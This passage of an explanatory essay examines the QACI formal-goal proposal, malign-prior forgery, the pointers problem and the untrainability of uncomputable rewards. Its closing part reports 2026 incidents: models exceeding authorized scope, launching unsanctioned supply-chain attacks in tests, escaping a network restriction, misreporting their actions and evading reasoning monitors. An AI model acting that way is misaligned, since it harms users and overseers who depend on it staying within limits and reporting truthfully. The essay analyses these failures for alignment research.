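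The preference for nearby times does not protect against forgers in other universes, which the formula treats as separate hypotheses. A long random file may not stop them either. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum coin toss occurs in some branch of the universe. An alien machine that fills a file with a million such tosses therefore produces an exact copy of the user's file in some branch. That branch has a weight of only 2^(−1,000,000), but if the user's laptop also relied on quantum coin tosses, the weight of the branch with the real file is reduced by the same factor, and a longer file would reduce both weights equally. Leake leaves open whether aliens could forge any file or observation this way, and would like someone who knows more physics to work it out.

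The alien machine would also have to answer in the user's place. When the formula replaces the file with a request for a scoring function, the machine would read the request and write the answer its makers prefer. Leake and Persson provisionally make the signature on each answer 2³¹ bits long, about 270 megabytes, so a valid signature would appear by chance extremely rarely. But forgers with enough computing power could calculate one.

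An oracle that evaluated the formula exactly would count every successful forgery at its full weight and could return the action the forgers prefer. More computing power therefore can't fix a mislocation, and it may make things worse, since an AI with less of it might never consider the forgers and just guess what the user would say.

Leake suggests these defences as directions for research. The reflecting user might find a decision theory that makes forgers less of a worry. Observations that fetch data from the internet might be harder to forge than fixed files. The formula might also tie the user's question more closely to the AI's own action.

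### The malign prior

Christiano made a broader version of this argument in a 2016 blog post. He argued that the universal prior, the general form of the simplicity prior, may be malign, meaning that agents inside its hypotheses could deliberately influence its predictions. The hypotheses are programs, and some short programs generate whole universes in which life could evolve. A story in the discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes people who spread through such a universe over an immense time and discover that their laws of physics are very simple in a certain computational model. They come to believe that they live "inside the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior".

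These people could write data in a place that a short program can find. They would copy what a predictor in another universe has observed so far, then alter what comes next at the point where the predictor has to make an important decision. If the program that finds their data is short enough, the predictor will assign significant probability to the altered continuation.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) explains why that program might be short. An ordinary hypothesis must describe the laws of physics and also pick out one sensor from everything else in the universe, including stars and dust clouds. A civilization that wants influence will simulate only worlds with decision-makers, which makes a particular decision-maker easier to pick out.

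Nobody knows the real bit counts, so the numbers here are invented. The ordinary hypothesis might need 300 bits for the laws and 400 to pick out the sensor, for a total of 700. The rival might need 300 bits for the simulators' laws, 300 for the laws they simulate and 60 to pick out one decision-maker and one moment, for a total of 660. The rival would then have about a trillion times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. If the simulators' own laws took 400 bits instead, the ordinary hypothesis would have about 10¹⁸ times the weight of the rival.

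Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the simulators' universe must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes extra bits. The simulators also need a great deal of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. A predictor that keeps observing should gradually assign less probability to their interference as important moments pass without it.

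QACI has no such later evidence. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a prediction task that is closer to a formal goal, in which a machine must predict what a person will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year. When the year ends, people can check the prediction against what the person actually wrote. The user in QACI never writes the answer that the formula refers to, so nobody can compare it with a forgery.

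The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the simulators could control the prior's predictions. The malign prior argument depends on a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control those predictions. One reply is that such gaps are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem much more efficiently than others. Defenders of QACI can't easily deny this gap, because they argue that an AI can reason usefully about a formula it can't run. If an AI can do this, alien forgers may be able to as well.

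A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests limiting the prior to programs below a certain length and running time, which makes it computable and keeps many of its good properties. Someone replies that a time limit would usually exclude our universe, since simulating it takes too much computation. A predictor might do well without our universe among its hypotheses by using efficient approximations, but QACI could not locate its user if its formula excluded the universe the user lives in.

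### Human concepts and the AI's model

QACI looks for data partly because data is easier to define than a person. Kosoy's PreDCA, in which an AI searches for the agent that created it, inspired the approach. Leake, however, wanted more assurance that such a search would find the user and not a nearby fly or the process of evolution. Defining a string of bits requires no theory of what an agent is, but the user still has to write a scoring function that refers to things people care about.

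John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes why this is difficult. People value things such as trees, cars and the happiness of strangers, which are latent variables in their models of the world, meaning quantities they infer instead of observing directly. People want the strangers to actually be happy, not just to look happy, so an AI should not merely raise people's estimates of their happiness. But some variables in a human model may correspond to nothing in reality. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that value.

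An AI that adopts the human model may therefore predict the world badly, while an AI that uses a better model may have no variable for what people value. Wentworth thinks some concepts will carry over. For instance, an alien could recognize trees because examining one tree helps predict others. The problem is identifying which concepts carry over and what they correspond to.

Wentworth objects to solving this by asking people to rank the AI's actions directly, because people can't work out all the effects of an action, their models may predict those effects wrongly, and some actions may not fit their models at all. Genetic engineering, for example, might not have fit premodern people's picture of the world. The hypothetical people in a formal goal have much more time, which helps them work out the effects and may let them learn better models. But when they replace an old concept, they also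 have to decide what to do with the value they attached to it. Someone who cared about ghosts might drop the value or transfer it to memories of the dead. Either decision is compatible with the formula, and computing it exactly would only show which one the person made.

Leake and Persson's formula gives the user's expression access to α, the initial state of the universe, and to the location of the question within it. To write "people are happy" as a condition on later states, the user must specify which arrangements of the universe's basic parts are people. They can spend as many repeated days on this as they need, but they have to solve the pointers problem or find a way around it, such as an action that keeps real people in charge of the decision.

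### An AI that takes a formula as its goal

Suppose the formula has found the right user and the user has written a good scoring function. Somebody still has to build an AI that acts on it. Leake and Persson assume a program of the type

AI : U → A,

where U is the set of scoring functions (not Christiano's utility function) and A is the set of actions. Given a mathematical expression for a scoring function, the program returns an action. In Leake's dialogue, Ritsuko says that the AI will care intrinsically about nothing except its output's expected score.

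This is a strong requirement. If designers replace a scoring function u with 1 − u, the AI should switch from looking for the best action to looking for the worst, even if nobody can evaluate the formula and even if the designers would hate the action's results. It must also value a high-scoring output more than anything it could gain by using that output to take over the world.

Ordinary training instead adjusts the numbers inside a network until its outputs match examples or earn high rewards. Trainers could give a network a million formulas that a computer can evaluate and reward it for choosing the highest-scoring action each time. A network that tries to maximize each formula would pass, but so would one that tries to predict which answer the grading program will reward. The two networks behave identically as long as the grading program evaluates the formulas correctly, but they may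 behave very differently when given QACI's formula, which no program can evaluate.

*How likely are malign priors over objectives* quotes an argument that when several models behave identically, the inductive biases of training determine which one it produces. Inductive biases are a training method's tendencies to find some solutions more readily than others. Researchers don't understand these biases well, so they can't count on training to find the network that cares about the formula. A network might also behave well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

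### Why somebody has to compute the reward

In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the model tries an action a on a task x and receives a reward r. The trainer then changes the model's adjustable numbers θ by

η · r · ∇ log π(a | x).

Here π(a | x) is the probability the model gives action a, ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and η is a small step size. Computing the update requires a number for r. If r is supposed to be the score that Christiano's U or QACI assigns to the action, the trainer doesn't have that number and can't make the update.

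The reward only has to be correct on average. If an action's true value is 0.67, a trainer could give a reward of 1 with a probability of 67 percent and 0 otherwise, and the errors would average out over many attempts. For QACI, it would be enough to draw one scoring function at random with the right weights and use its score for the action as the reward. But nobody can make even one such draw, because that would require finding the user and carrying out the hypothetical reflection.

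The objection "that's not computable" is much stronger against a training signal than against a goal. An AI that already has the goal can reason about the formula's value without computing it, but a trainer who wants to instil the goal through rewards must use something that people or machines can evaluate, such as a simpler formula, human ratings or the verdicts of debate judges. Any of these would be a proxy, and the trainer would have to hope that the model learns to pursue the formula itself.

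Another option is to give the formula as an instruction to a model that already follows instructions. Nobody needs a reward for this formula, because the model has learned from rewards on other tasks. This is the easiest option today, but the model must follow this instruction, whose results nobody can check, as reliably as it follows instructions that its trainers could grade.

### What proponents answer and what they withhold

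Leake's answer is to design a different kind of AI. Ritsuko says that people trying to align language models are "chasing a chimera", because powerful AI does not look like a language model. She admits that it is hard to build an AI that cares only about its output's score, but she hopes it will be easier than building one that behaves well in every respect, because she considers the task narrower and much better defined.

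The dialogue doesn't explain how to build such an AI. Ritsuko says the characters haven't discussed this because work on making an AI pursue a formal goal is much more hazardous than work on the goal itself. She asks people with ideas to get in touch privately and "definitely not publish them". Leake also marks some related questions as possibly too dangerous to publish, including how to turn the one-action AI into one that acts continuously and how to keep it from causing harmful side effects. The secrecy is understandable, since a method that works for any formula would also work for a disastrous one.

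Ritsuko also argues that the lack of a published method is little evidence that the problem is difficult. If somebody published one before the world was safe, she says, everyone would soon die, so living people would never see it. If she is right about the danger, the lack of a published method is not evidence that the problem is either easy or hard. It also gives outsiders no reason to think that a solution exists, and the secrecy leaves them unable to check.

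### What models do with stated limits in 2026

As of November 2026, no known published method reliably makes a trained model adopt an arbitrary formula as its goal. Leading developers describe the conduct they want in ordinary language, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a November 2026 revision organizes OpenAI's document around five values, including being faithful to human intent and minimizing harm. He notes that these values often conflict, so the document must address trade-offs. In the document, OpenAI also tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of their instructions.

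The field is far from being able to install a formula in a trained system, as OpenAI's difficulties with a much simpler demand show. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what it had done. In some tests it went beyond its assigned task without checking back, or did not accurately disclose its actions.

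The same model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports Jain's view that it remains hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permissions. One possible explanation is that a grader can recognize a finished task more easily than an unauthorized step along the way, but OpenAI had not yet identified the cause. According to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Engadget), the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. This training would again require a reward that somebody can compute.

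The UK AI Security Institute's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra give more direct evidence about models that understand a limit and cross it anyway. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* (Eastern Eye) reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less extensively. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In some runs, Astra continued after the testers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the limit and then took it, arguing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

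The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Nobody had tried to give it a formal goal, so its failures don't directly show how an AI built as Leake proposes would behave. But they are a reason to doubt that a trained model will pursue a formula once it understands what the formula means.

QACI also relies on confinement, which failed in a separate incident. On 20 September an internal OpenAI model in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around a restriction on its network access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*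 (2026), OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The company's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The day before the release, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin independently checking its models' alignment and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Such assessors can compare a model's actions with the limits in its instructions, but they would have no correct scores to compare with the choices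 of an AI pursuing Christiano's U.
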